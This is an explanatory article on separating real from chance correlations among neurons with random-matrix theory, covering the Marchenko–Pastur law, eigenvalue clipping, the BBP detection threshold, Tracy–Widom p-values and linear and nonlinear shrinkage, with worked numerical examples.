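# Separating real from chance correlations among neurons with random-matrix denoising

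## Chance correlations and the spectrum they produce

Random-matrix denoising is a statistical method for telling real correlations from chance ones in data with many variables and a limited number of samples. It uses a 1967 theorem that predicts the overall pattern of correlations among unrelated variables at a given sample size. The method treats structure that stands out from this prediction as possibly real and the rest as noise. Physicists first compared the theorem with stock returns in the late 1990s, as Caravelli (2025) recounts in *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems*. Researchers in neuroscience, genomics and climate science have since adopted the method.

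Neuroscientists record hundreds or thousands of neurons at once, and researchers who study artificial neural networks can read the output of every neuron. Both groups look for co-activation, the tendency of neurons to be active on the same samples, because neurons that are active together may share a function. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons, and in any finite data set some pairs will appear correlated by chance. Random-matrix theory provides an estimate of how much correlation to expect by chance. It is much less clear that the theory fits neural activations, which rarely follow a bell curve and come from samples that resemble their neighbours.

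### From activations to a correlation matrix

Let N be the number of neurons and T the number of samples. A sample is either one token (a word or piece of a word) of text passing through a language model or one time bin of a brain recording. Each neuron has one activation per sample, which is the number it outputs on that sample. The activations form a table with N rows and T columns, called the activation matrix.

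Neurons differ in their typical level and range, so the rows need a common scale before anyone compares them. Standardisation supplies it: from each activation, subtract that neuron's average over the T samples, then divide by that neuron's standard deviation, the typical distance from its average. Every row now has mean zero and variance one. If yᵢₜ is the standardised activation of neuron i on sample t, the Pearson correlation between neurons i and j is the average of their products:

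rᵢⱼ = (1/T) Σₜ yᵢₜ yⱼₜ

The result lies between −1 and 1. It is positive when the two neurons tend to be above their averages on the same samples, and negative when one tends to be above its average while the other is below. It measures only linear dependence, so two neurons can have a correlation of zero and still depend on each other nonlinearly.

The correlation matrix is the N × N table of all these numbers. It is symmetric, and its diagonal entries are all 1 because every neuron correlates perfectly with itself, which leaves N(N − 1)/2 distinct correlations. In *Cleaning large Correlation Matrices*, Bun, Bouchaud and Potters (2016) base their review of the field on the difference between two versions of this matrix. The sample correlation matrix is computed from T samples. The population correlation matrix is the one that unlimited samples from the same source would give, so it can never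 be observed. Denoising is an attempt to bring the sample matrix closer to the population matrix.

### Patterns and the variance they carry

Half a million correlations are hard to interpret pair by pair. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the correlation matrix describe them instead as patterns across the whole population of neurons.

A pattern of activity across the N neurons can be described by giving each neuron a positive or negative weight, with the squares of the weights adding up to one. The pattern's strength on a given sample is the sum of the neurons' standardised activations, each multiplied by its weight. The first eigenvector of the correlation matrix is the set of weights that makes the variance of this strength over the T samples as large as possible, and the first eigenvalue is that variance. Each later eigenvector maximises the variance among patterns at right angles to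 all the earlier ones, and its eigenvalue is the variance it reaches. The N eigenvalues together form the spectrum of the matrix.

Each neuron has variance one after standardisation, so the N eigenvalues sum to N and average one, which makes one the natural reference value. For two neurons with correlation r, the eigenvalues are 1 + r, for the pattern in which both rise together, and 1 − r, for the pattern in which one rises as the other falls. For k neurons that all correlate at the same level r, the shared pattern has an eigenvalue of 1 + (k − 1)r, so fifty neurons with mutual correlations of only 0.1 produce an eigenvalue of 5.9. If the neurons are all uncorrelated, every eigenvalue of the population matrix is exactly one, and no pattern carries more variance than any other.

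### Chance correlation and confounded correlation

Two unrelated neurons can be correlated in a data set for two different reasons.

A chance correlation is present in the sample but absent from the population, and it shrinks as independent samples are added. A confounded correlation comes from a shared cause, such as a common input to both neurons, and it persists in any amount of data. Writers call both "spurious". *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) uses the word for high sample correlations among uncorrelated variables, which occur when there are many variables. *A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls* uses it for the inference that two brain signals interact directly when a third signal actually drives both.

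In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the confounded case by simulating two unconnected neurons and adding the same slowly drifting signal to both. The neurons became substantially correlated, and a standard regression gave a nonzero estimate of the connection from one to the other. The estimate stayed far from the true value of zero at every sample size. When the simulated experimenter stimulated one neuron at random with a laser and used only the variation that the laser caused, the estimate converged on zero.

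Random-matrix denoising addresses only chance correlations. A common input creates a real correlation among the neurons that receive it, so the corresponding pattern has a large eigenvalue and the method correctly keeps it. An eigenvalue that survives denoising is therefore evidence that some neurons vary together, but not that any of them affects another.

### A thousand unrelated neurons

Suppose we record N = 1,000 mutually independent neurons on T = 4,000 independent samples. The neurons form 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 pairs, and the true correlation of every pair is zero.

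The sample correlations are not zero. Each is an average of 4,000 products that are positive about as often as negative, and such an average typically differs from zero by about 1/√T, which here is 0.016. Across all the pairs, the correlations follow a bell curve of that width. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) compares the correlations found in a real data set with this same curve. About 0.27% of a bell curve lies more than three standard deviations from its centre. In an experiment with one pair of neurons, a correlation that far out (beyond ±0.047) would look convincing. Among 499,500 pairs, about 1,350 exceed that threshold by chance, so the average neuron has between two and three chance correlations of this size. The largest chance correlation among all the pairs will be around 0.075.

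A stricter cut-off, such as five standard deviations, would remove nearly all of these chance correlations. It would also remove every real correlation weaker than 0.08, even though many weak correlations can together form a strong pattern. If all 1,000 neurons shared a common signal that gave each pair a correlation of 0.005, a third of the noise on any one pair, no test of single pairs would detect it. Yet the shared pattern would have an eigenvalue of 1 + 999 × 0.005, or about 6. *High-Dimensional Inference with the generalized Hopfield Model* (2011) describes the same effect in a model of N interacting units, where a pattern changes each correlation by an amount of order 1/N and the changes add up in the largest eigenvalue. This is the main reason to look at the spectrum, although chance correlations add up there too.

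### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Marchenko and Pastur (1967) proved a theorem that determines how far chance correlations add up. In *Distribution of eigenvalues for some sets of random matrices*, they were working on a physics problem, the energy levels of disordered systems, and studied matrices built by adding together many independent random pieces. A sample correlation matrix is such a sum, with one piece for each sample. They proved that the spectrum stops being random as the matrix grows, because the proportion of eigenvalues below any given value approaches a fixed number.

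For independent, standardised variables the answer depends on a single quantity, the ratio q = N/T. The eigenvalues fill a continuous band, the bulk, between a lower edge λ₋ and an upper edge λ₊:

λ₋ = (1 − √q)²  and  λ₊ = (1 + √q)²

Within the band, their density at the value λ is

ρ(λ) = √[(λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)] / (2πqλ)

and outside it the density is zero. If there are more neurons than samples, so that q is above one, a fraction 1 − 1/q of the eigenvalues is also exactly zero, because T samples can vary along at most T different patterns. The 1967 paper itself states the edges as τ(1 ± √c)², where c is the number of samples per variable, the inverse of q, and τ is a scale factor. Setting τ = q turns that expression into the modern one.

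In the example, q = 1,000/4,000 = 0.25 and √q = 0.5, so the bulk runs from 0.25 to 2.25, even though every true eigenvalue is one. The density peaks at 0.45 and falls off slowly to the right. Of the 1,000 sample eigenvalues, about 190 exceed 1.5 and about 34 exceed 2. An analyst who did not know the law might well interpret the few dozen patterns that each carry more than twice the variance of a single neuron, although they arise entirely by chance.

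The effect also occurs in small matrices. In *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices*, Johnstone gives a typical draw for ten independent variables and ten samples, where q = 1 and the law puts the edges at 0 and 4. The ten eigenvalues ranged from 0.003 to 3.07, a factor of about 1,000, although the true value of each is one.

### Why the ratio matters

With enough samples, chance has little effect on any single correlation, regardless of the number of neurons. Its effect on the spectrum does depend on the number of neurons, so a sample large enough to estimate single correlations well can still be too small for the spectrum, as a few cases show.

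| Neurons (N) | Samples (T) | q | Typical size of one chance correlation | Bulk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.032 | 0 to 4 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.25 to 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.71 to 1.34 |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.25 to 2.25 |

Collecting ten times as many samples narrows the bulk considerably if the number of neurons stays at 1,000. If the number of neurons also increases tenfold, each correlation is still more accurate, but the bulk stays the same width.

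The average squared eigenvalue equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the matrix, divided by N. Each neuron's row contains a one on the diagonal and N − 1 chance correlations whose squares average 1/T, so the squares in each row add up to about 1 + N/T. Since the eigenvalues themselves average one, their variance is about N/T, which is q. More samples make each chance correlation smaller and more neurons make them more numerous, so the variance stays about the same when N and T grow in proportion. In the example the variance is 0.25, so a typical eigenvalue differs from its true value of one by about 0.5. Bun and colleagues derive a general version that allows for real correlations, in which the variance of the sample spectrum is that of the population spectrum plus q.

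Overfitting can also explain the upper edge. The top eigenvector is the weighting, out of all possible ones, whose combination varies most across the samples. Finding it involves adjusting N weights to fit T samples, and four samples per weight leave a lot of room to find a combination that happens to vary strongly in these particular samples. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* shows that in a large enough set of irrelevant variables, the best combination of only four can correlate highly with a variable that is independent of them all. The number of samples per weight, 1/q, limits this overfitting.

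The same dependence appears in *Resolving non-neutrality across scales in a hyperdiverse tropical forest* (2026), which uses the law to find structure in a forest census. With the number of variables fixed at 100, the noise band widens at coarser spatial scales because there are fewer samples.

### What the law assumes

The analyst tests the hypothesis that the neurons are independent of one another, hoping to find a departure from it. The test is meaningful only if the other conditions hold.

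- The samples are independent of one another. Burda and Jarosz (2021), in *Cleaning large-dimensional covariance matrices for correlated samples*, treat this as the simplest case and extend the theory beyond it. When successive samples resemble each other, T overstates the effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would give the same noise.
- The variables have comparable variances. Standardisation takes care of this for the neurons, at the price of dividing by standard deviations that are themselves estimates. Dörnemann and Heiny (2022), in *Limiting spectral distribution for large sample correlation matrices*, review proofs that this last step leaves the bulk and both edges unchanged in the limit, provided that the fourth moment (the average fourth power of the activations) is finite.
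- The tails are moderate, meaning that extreme activations are not too frequent or too large. The activations need not follow a bell curve. Dörnemann and Heiny show that the shape of the bulk survives even some distributions with an infinite fourth moment. The largest eigenvalue is more delicate. For the unstandardised version of the matrix, according to *Almost sure convergence of the largest and smallest eigenvalues* (2020), it settles to a fixed limit only if the fourth moment is finite. That matters because the upper edge is the part of the law that denoising relies on most.
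- N and T are both large. The law is exact only in the limit. At finite size the edge blurs a little, by an amount that Bun and colleagues put at the order of T to the power −2/3, which with 4,000 samples comes to less than a hundredth.

Real data contain both structure and noise, and there are three main ways to separate them. Clipping keeps the eigenvalues above the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law and sets those below it to a single value. Shrinkage adjusts every eigenvalue by a formula, without drawing a line between signal and noise. The third approach is to test against the data themselves, either by shuffling them until any real correlation is gone or by checking the result on fresh samples. *Freeness in cognitive science* (2023) gives a small example of shuffling, in which the spectrum of a scalp recording of the author's own resting brain did not fit the Marchenko–Pastur law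 until the recording was shuffled.

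## The case for clipping at the random-matrix edge

Clipping is the simplest of these approaches, and Bun and colleagues describe it as perhaps the first estimator of large correlation matrices from random-matrix theory. It began in finance, where Laloux, Cizeau and colleagues proposed in *Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices* that the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law could separate information from noise. They later added a rule for cleaning the matrix.

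### The recipe

1. Standardise each neuron's activations to mean zero and variance one, and compute the N × N sample correlation matrix.
2. Decompose the matrix into its eigenvalues λₖ and eigenvectors uₖ.
3. Compute the upper edge, (1 + √q)², from the number of neurons and the number of samples.
4. Keep every eigenvalue above the edge, and replace all the others by their average, λ̄.
5. Rebuild the matrix from the new eigenvalues and the original eigenvectors.
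6. Restore the ones on the diagonal, which the rebuilding disturbs slightly.

Using the average in step 4 keeps the sum of the eigenvalues (the trace of the matrix) at N. If the K outliers sum to S, the average is λ̄ = (N − S)/(N − K), usually a little below one. Setting the bulk eigenvalues to zero instead would delete most of each neuron's variance and leave a matrix with no inverse.

Averaging has a simple effect on the individual correlations. For two different neurons i and j, the rebuilt matrix contains

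cᵢⱼ = Σₖ (λₖ − λ̄) uₖᵢ uₖⱼ

where the sum runs over the outliers only and uₖᵢ is the weight of neuron i in pattern k. The bulk contributes nothing. If no eigenvalue exceeds the edge, every cleaned correlation is zero.

The diagonal entries average one after step 5, but they are slightly above one for neurons with large weights in the outlier patterns and slightly below one for the rest. An analyst can divide each entry of the matrix by the square root of the product of the two neurons' diagonal entries, which guarantees a valid correlation matrix, or overwrite the diagonal with ones. Bun and colleagues show that overwriting amounts to a factor model, in which each outlier pattern is a signal that many neurons share and the rest of each neuron's variance is noise specific to that neuron.

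Clipping can make estimated correlations much more accurate. In the earlier example, where a common signal gives every pair a correlation of 0.005, clipping reduces the typical error from 0.016 to about 0.002 because it requires estimating only 1,000 weights instead of 499,500 separate correlations.

### Correcting the edge for a dominant pattern

The formula for the edge treats all of each neuron's variance as noise. When one strong pattern runs through the whole population, less variance is left for the noise, and the bulk becomes narrower than the formula predicts. Laloux and colleagues met this problem at once, because the largest eigenvalue of their stock data was 25 times the predicted edge. Their correction removes the variance of that eigenvalue before computing the edge:

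σ² = 1 − λ₁/N  and  λ₊ = σ²(1 + √q)²

Suppose changes in arousal raise and lower the activity of all 1,000 neurons together and give each pair a correlation of 0.15. The largest eigenvalue is then about 151, σ² is 0.85, and the edge falls from 2.25 to 1.91. Clipping at the uncorrected edge of 2.25 would discard a real pattern with a sample eigenvalue of 2.1.

Akama (2022), in *Correlation matrix of equi-correlated normal population*, proves the simplest case. If Gaussian variables all share the same correlation ρ, then λ₁/N converges to ρ and the bulk follows the Marchenko–Pastur law scaled by 1 − ρ, so the correction is exact in the limit. The proof extends to several shared factors, provided that the variables' responses to them approach common values. But neurons often respond very unequally to a common input, which leaves some with more private noise than others, so no single σ² describes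 them all.

### What its users see in it

The main attraction of clipping is that its threshold comes from N and T alone. Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the dominant patterns in data, has no such rule, so analysts often keep enough patterns to account for a chosen share of the variance, such as 90%. Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025) make this argument for artificial networks in *RMT-KD*, contrasting "rigorous statistical principles" with "ad hoc cutoffs". They compress a network by keeping only the activation patterns whose eigenvalues exceed the edge. Neuroscientists have used the same edge to count cell assemblies, groups of neurons that tend to fire together.

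Clipping also replaces half a million pairwise tests, and the strict cut-off they require, with a single comparison.

Users of clipping can also argue that it discards little useful information from the bulk. Bun and colleagues show that the squared overlap between a bulk eigenvector and any true eigenvector is of order 1/N, about the same as for a random direction. The differences among the bulk eigenvalues distort any calculation that inverts the matrix, such as a regression of one neuron on the others. With q = 0.25, the smallest sample eigenvalue for independent neurons is about 0.25, so its inverse is 4 when it should be 1. Clipping raises this eigenvalue to the bulk average.

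The claim that clipping needs no tuning is weaker in practice than in theory, because researchers have tuned the noise variance σ², though not the threshold directly. Laloux and colleagues got a better fit by treating σ² as adjustable, which lowered it from 0.85 to 0.74. Ettori and colleagues start their estimate of σ² from a chosen quantile of the eigenvalues. A higher quantile removes more patterns, and they found the best balance between accuracy and compression at a quantile of 40% to 50%.

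### The spiked model and the detection threshold

Clipping can only keep a pattern that produces an outlier, so its value depends on how strong a real pattern must be to produce one. Statisticians usually study this with the spiked model, in which a few population eigenvalues (the spikes) differ from one and the rest equal one. For neurons, this means a few groups share signals and everything else is independent noise.

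Let ℓ be the largest population eigenvalue. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found an abrupt change at ℓ = 1 + √q, now called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché or BBP transition. At or below this detection threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue converges to the upper edge, exactly as it would with no pattern at all. Above the threshold, it leaves the bulk and converges to

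λ = ℓ(1 + q/(ℓ − 1))

The original proof covers complex-valued Gaussian data, and Baik and colleagues conjectured that real-valued data have the same threshold. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved it for real-valued data too, Gaussian or not, as long as the fourth moment is finite. They also simulated 1,000 variables and 2,000 samples with planted population eigenvalues of 3 and 4, for which the formula predicts sample eigenvalues of 3.75 and 4.67. Gaussian data gave 3.78 and 4.59, and variables that were either −1 or 1 gave 3.76 and 4.67. With 100 variables and 200 samples, the errors grew to as much as 0.2.

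These results are for covariance matrices. Dividing the covariances by estimated standard deviations turns them into correlations. Morales-Jimenez, Johnstone and colleagues (2018) proved in *Asymptotics of eigenstructure of sample correlation matrices for high-dimensional spiked models* that this division changes neither the threshold nor the limiting position of the outlier. It often makes the outlier vary less from one data set to the next.

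The sample eigenvalue is always larger than ℓ because of overfitting, which tilts the top eigenvector away from the true pattern. The squared overlap measures the tilt. To compute it, multiply the two patterns' weights neuron by neuron, add up the products and square the sum. It is one for identical patterns and zero for patterns at right angles. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives its limit above the threshold as

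overlap² = (1 − q/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + q/(ℓ − 1))

For the example, where q = 0.25 and the threshold is 1.5, the two formulas give these values:

| Population eigenvalue ℓ | Sample eigenvalue | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 2.25 (the edge) | 0 |
| 1.6 | 2.27 | 0.22 |
| 1.99 | 2.49 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 6.30 | 0.94 |

Clipping leaves an outlier's eigenvalue inflated and its eigenvector tilted. The rival method, shrinkage, starts from the problem of the inflated eigenvalue.

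Baik and colleagues wrote that the critical value came out of their computations and that they had no intuitive reason for it yet. The formulas are consistent with each other, though. At ℓ = 1 + √q, the outlier's position is exactly (1 + √q)², the largest variance that a combination of pure noise reaches, and the squared overlap falls to zero. Johnstone writes that "nothing can be estimated" by ordinary principal component analysis when ℓ is below this value.

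### A common confusion about the threshold

The threshold of 1.5 applies to the population eigenvalue ℓ, which nobody can observe, and the edge of 2.25 applies to the sample eigenvalue. Some authors measure a pattern by ℓ, for which the threshold is 1 + √q, and others by the strength it adds to the noise, ℓ − 1, for which the threshold is √q.

Ettori (2026), in *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, defines a spike by its added strength but gives the threshold for ℓ, which is 1 + √q. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) contains the same mismatch and also equates the threshold with a population eigenvalue above the upper edge (2.25 in the example). The error is harmless when an analyst compares sample eigenvalues with the upper edge, as the compression method in *RMT-KD* does, but it would mislead anyone planning an experiment. Enough samples will reveal any pattern,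 because the threshold for added strength is √q, which shrinks towards zero as samples are added. If the threshold were 1 + √q, no amount of data could reveal a pattern with an added strength below one.

### A broad weak group and a small tight one

A group of m neurons with mutual correlation ρ has ℓ = 1 + (m − 1)ρ, as before, so it produces an outlier if (m − 1)ρ exceeds √q. Detection therefore depends roughly on the size of the group multiplied by the strength of its correlations, whereas a pairwise test responds only to the strength.

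Suppose that the recording of 1,000 neurons contains two such groups, one broad and weak and the other small and tight.

| | Broad group | Tight group |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons (m) | 100 | 5 |
| Correlation of each pair (ρ) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| The same, in standard deviations of chance | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| Population eigenvalue ℓ (threshold 1.5) | 1.99 | 1.4 |
| Sample eigenvalue (edge 2.25) | 2.49 | no outlier |
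| Squared overlap | 0.59 | 0 |
| Samples needed to reach five standard deviations per pair | 250,000 | 2,500 |
| Samples needed to reach the detection threshold | about 1,000 | 6,250 |

Clipping keeps the broad group, which no pairwise test on 4,000 samples could find because each of its correlations is smaller than the typical chance correlation. With a squared overlap of 0.59, the eigenvector is also accurate enough to identify most of the members. Their weights centre on 0.077 and those of the other neurons on zero, both with a scatter of about 0.02. A cut-off halfway between would correctly identify about 97 of the 100 members and wrongly include about 25 of the other 900 neurons.

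For the tight group, a pairwise cut-off works better than clipping. A cut-off at five standard deviations would detect about nine of the group's ten correlations, with almost no false alarms among the other pairs. Clipping averages the group's eigenvalue into the bulk, which typically reduces the correlations among the five neurons from 0.1 to below 0.001. The problem is worst for a single pair, where ℓ is 1 + ρ, so even a correlation of 0.45, which is 28 standard deviations above chance, leaves ℓ below the threshold.

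Clipping reaches its threshold with fewer samples than a pairwise test at five standard deviations if m − 1 is greater than √N/5. This condition does not depend on ρ or on the number of samples. It requires groups of at least 8 neurons when 1,000 are recorded and at least 22 when 10,000 are recorded, so clipping misses larger groups as more neurons are recorded.

This is because every additional neuron raises q, even if it is unrelated to the group. If the experimenter had recorded only 500 neurons, including the same five, the threshold would be 1.35 and the tight group would produce an outlier. Johnstone describes one method that exploits this by first selecting a smaller set of variables and then looking for patterns among them. *Sparse PCA* (2024), part of a literature on patterns that involve only a few variables, starts from the failure of ordinary principal component analysis below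 the BBP threshold.

Clipping therefore works well for broad, weak patterns but poorly for small, tight groups. An analyst who expects both also needs a pairwise test. The cleaned matrix should not be the only record of which neurons are correlated, because clipping may set a correlation to zero even when it was obvious in the raw data.

### Attaching a p-value to the largest eigenvalue

The Tracy–Widom distribution describes how the largest eigenvalue of pure noise scatters around the upper edge in a finite data set. In the scaling that Baik and colleagues quote for real data,

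λ₁ ≈ (1 + √q)² + sX, with s = (1 + √q)^(4/3) q^(−1/6) T^(−2/3)

where X is a random number from the Tracy–Widom distribution. Its mean is about −1.2 and its standard deviation about 1.3, with a longer tail on the right than on the left. To obtain a p-value, subtract the edge from the largest sample eigenvalue, divide by s, and look up how often X is at least that large. Morales-Jimenez and colleagues note that the same law holds for the correlation matrices of independent variables.

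In the example, s is 0.0086 and the largest noise eigenvalue is typically about 2.24. It exceeds the edge of 2.25 in about 17% of data sets, 2.258 in 5%, and 2.267 in 1%. An analyst who clips exactly at the edge will therefore keep a meaningless pattern in about one in six recordings of unrelated neurons. Clipping slightly above the edge prevents most of these errors.

The broad group's eigenvalue of 2.49 lies 28 units of s above the edge, so chance would practically never produce it. It varies by only about 0.04 between recordings, so the group would pass the test in nearly all of them. A pattern with ℓ = 1.6 has an expected eigenvalue of 2.27, which is significant at about the 1% level, but the squared overlap is only 0.22, so most of the eigenvector is noise. A small p-value is therefore evidence that a pattern exists, but not that the weights describe it well.

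When there may be several patterns, Bun and colleagues describe testing for them one at a time. The analyst compares the largest eigenvalue with the edge plus a Tracy–Widom margin. If the eigenvalue exceeds this threshold, the analyst removes its pattern from the data by regression, recomputes the edge for q − 1/T, and tests the largest eigenvalue of what remains. The procedure stops when an eigenvalue falls short, and the number that exceeded the threshold estimates the number of patterns. In finance, *Community-level Contagion among Diverse Financial Assets* (Nguyen, Bezbradica and Crane, 2025) uses Tracy–Widom theory to remove noise from correlations.

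The distribution is narrow, which makes the test powerful but also very sensitive to a misplaced edge. Suppose neighbouring samples are slightly similar, so that the 4,000 samples carry only as much information as 3,600 independent ones. The true edge is then about 2.33 instead of 2.25. Unrelated neurons would typically produce an eigenvalue more than eight units of s above 2.25, and the test would give it a p-value below one in a hundred million.

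## The case for shrinking every eigenvalue instead

Clipping treats eigenvalues just above and just below the upper edge very differently. In the example, where the edge is 2.25, an eigenvalue of 2.24 becomes about 1, while one of 2.26 is unchanged. Shrinkage replaces this jump with a formula that gives every eigenvalue its own correction.

Bun and colleagues, who favour shrinkage, object that clipping leaves the outliers at their inflated sample values, although the best replacement for a large outlier is about 2q lower. Clipping also gives all the other eigenvalues the same value, which is right only if the bulk contains only noise. The edge depends on q, and the value of q that best fits the observed bulk often differs from N/T, especially in financial data. Similarity between successive samples or real structure inside the bulk can cause this mismatch. Some analysts therefore fit q to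 the spectrum or keep a fixed share of the largest eigenvalues, but no theoretical rule sets that share.

### The best eigenvalue for an inexact eigenvector

Ledoit and Wolf (2012), in *Nonlinear Shrinkage Estimation of Large-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, keep the sample eigenvectors uₖ and look for the new eigenvalues ξₖ that minimize the sum of squared differences between the entries of the rebuilt matrix and those of the population matrix C.

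Rotating both matrices into the coordinates of the sample eigenvectors does not change the sum of these squares. In the new coordinates, the estimate has the values ξₖ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while C has the entries uⱼᵀCuₖ. The choice of eigenvalues has no effect on the errors off the diagonal. The errors on the diagonal vanish if

ξₖ = uₖᵀCuₖ

This is the true variance along the sample eigenvector, meaning the variance the pattern's strength would have over unlimited new samples. Statisticians call it the oracle eigenvalue because computing it directly requires knowing C. Bongiorno and Lamrani (2024) note in *Quantifying the Information Lost in Optimal Covariance Matrix Cleaning* that, for Gaussian data, the eigenvalues that minimise squared error also minimise the information lost by using the estimate in place of C.

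Writing ℓⱼ for the population eigenvalues and vⱼ for the population eigenvectors gives an equivalent formula:

ξₖ = Σⱼ ℓⱼ (uₖ · vⱼ)²

The oracle eigenvalue is thus an average of the population eigenvalues, weighted by the squared overlaps between the sample eigenvector and each population eigenvector.

The broad group of 100 neurons had a population eigenvalue of 1.99, a sample eigenvalue of 2.49 and a squared overlap of 0.595. The remaining 0.405 of the sample eigenvector's squared length lies in directions where the true variance is about 1. The best replacement for the sample eigenvalue is therefore 0.595 × 1.99 + 0.405 × 1, or about 1.59.

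The best value lies below the true eigenvalue because the sample eigenvector is tilted away from the true one. Even if we knew that the group's pattern had a variance of 1.99, we should not assign that variance to a direction that only partly matches the pattern. Bun and colleagues show that ξ = ℓ²/λ for an outlier, so the sample eigenvalue is above the true one and the oracle eigenvalue is below it by the same factor, here 1.25. In *Spectrum Estimation*, Ledoit and Wolf (2013) believe they were the first to notice that the variance along a sample eigenvector equals neither the sample eigenvalue nor the population one.

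The total squared error over all pairs of neurons shows how much the choice matters when the group is the only real structure in the recording:

| Estimate | Group's eigenvalue | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sample matrix | 2.49 | about 250 |
| Clipping | 2.49 | 1.5 |
| All correlations set to zero | 1 | 1.0 |
| Clipping, with the true eigenvalue | 1.99 | 0.8 |
| Clipping, with the oracle eigenvalue | 1.59 | 0.6 |

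Clipping removes more than 99% of the error in the raw matrix, but keeping this pattern at its sample eigenvalue gives a larger error than discarding it. With q = 0.25, the same is true of any outlier with a sample eigenvalue below about 2.67. Shrinking the eigenvalue matters much less for strong patterns. For example, a pattern with a population eigenvalue of 6 has a sample eigenvalue of 6.30 and an oracle eigenvalue of 5.71.

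Small eigenvalues need the opposite correction, because overfitting makes them too small. The oracle eigenvalues still average one, but they are less spread out than the population eigenvalues, which are less spread out than the sample eigenvalues.

The best eigenvalues are different if the analyst needs the inverse of the matrix. In the example, the best replacement falls from 1.59 to 1.42. Ledoit and Wolf report markedly better results from estimating the inverse directly. But Bartz (2016) found in *Cross-validation based Nonlinear Shrinkage* that the choice changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in simulated classification tasks.

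### Linear shrinkage

The simplest form of shrinkage moves every eigenvalue the same fraction of the way towards the average:

λₖ → αλₖ + (1 − α), with α between 0 and 1

This is the same as multiplying every correlation between two different neurons by α. Chance adds about q to the variance of the sample eigenvalues, so if the population eigenvalues have variance V, the best α is V/(V + q), the fraction of the sample eigenvalues' variance that is real. An analyst can estimate V by subtracting q from the variance of the sample eigenvalues.

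Linear shrinkage applies the same α to every eigenvalue, which is a serious limitation when most of them are noise. If the 100-neuron group is the only structure, V is about 0.001 and the best α is about 0.004. This α reduces every correlation to 0.4% of its sample value and the group's eigenvalue from 2.49 to 1.006. The total squared error falls from 250 to about 1.0, but the group practically disappears.

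Ledoit and Wolf, who derived the optimal linear formula in 2004, describe it as a first approximation to a nonlinear problem. The formula captures most of the possible improvement when q is large or the population eigenvalues are close together, but very little when q is small or the eigenvalues are widely dispersed. According to Bun and colleagues, it is optimal for one family of random population matrices, the inverse-Wishart, whose eigenvalues form a smooth band without outliers.

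### The Ledoit–Péché formula

Nonlinear shrinkage allows a different correction at each point of the spectrum. In 2011 Olivier Ledoit and Sandrine Péché, one of the discoverers of the BBP transition, published a formula for the oracle eigenvalues of large matrices:

ξ(λ) = λ / [(1 − q + qλh(λ))² + (πqλρ(λ))²]

Here ρ(λ) is the density of sample eigenvalues at λ, and h(λ) is the average of 1/(λ − λⱼ) over the other sample eigenvalues λⱼ. If most of the others lie below λ, h is positive and tends to lower the eigenvalue; if most lie above, h is negative and tends to raise it. *D-meson semileptonic decays to pseudoscalars from four-flavor lattice QCD* (2022), a particle-physics paper that applies the method, describes the effect as a local attraction towards denser parts of the spectrum. The correction disappears as q approaches zero.

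The formula does not contain C, even though the oracle eigenvalue is defined in terms of C, a result Bun and colleagues call "a kind of 'miracle'" of large matrices. The formula can omit C because, in a large matrix, the squared overlaps settle to averages that depend only on q and the population eigenvalues, and the general form of the Marchenko–Pastur law links the population eigenvalues to the distribution of the sample eigenvalues, which the analyst can observe.

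For unrelated neurons, the formula gives exactly 1 throughout the bulk, so it agrees with clipping there. For an outlier, where the density ρ is zero, it gives ℓ²/λ, and the analyst doesn't need to know ℓ. The formula also has no jump at the edge. A sample eigenvalue of 2.26 becomes 1.10, so a noise eigenvalue that falls just above the edge does little harm.

The analyst must estimate ρ and h from a finite list of eigenvalues. Bun and colleagues smooth the spectrum over a distance of about 1/√N, which works well for most eigenvalues but underestimates the smallest. With 1,000 unrelated neurons and q = 0.25, the smallest eigenvalue would come out at about 0.7 instead of 1, so Bun and colleagues add a correction at the lower end of the spectrum. Ledoit and Wolf originally estimated the population eigenvalues numerically, by searching for a set that would produce the observed spectrum. *Analytical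 Nonlinear Shrinkage of Large-Dimensional Covariance Matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2020) replaces this search with an explicit formula based on smoothing.

The Ledoit–Péché formula resolves only part of the objection about q. It does not assume that the bulk is pure noise, but it contains q and assumes independent samples, so correlations between successive samples distort its results too. Burda and Jarosz developed a version for correlated samples.

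### Measuring the variance on held-out samples

An analyst can also estimate the oracle eigenvalues without random-matrix theory. Since each is the variance of a sample pattern over new samples, it is enough to hold some samples back and measure it:

1. Divide the samples into ten equal parts, or folds.
2. Compute the eigenvectors from nine folds.
3. Measure the variance of the tenth fold along each of these training eigenvectors.
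4. Repeat with each fold held out in turn, and average the ten results for the first eigenvector, for the second, and so on.
5. Smooth the averages so that they never increase from one eigenvector to the next.
6. Rebuild the matrix from these values and the eigenvectors of the full data set.

The held-out samples are not used to choose the weights, so overfitting cannot inflate their variance. For the 100-neuron group, the expected result is about 1.55, slightly below 1.59 because the training eigenvectors come from 3,600 samples instead of 4,000.

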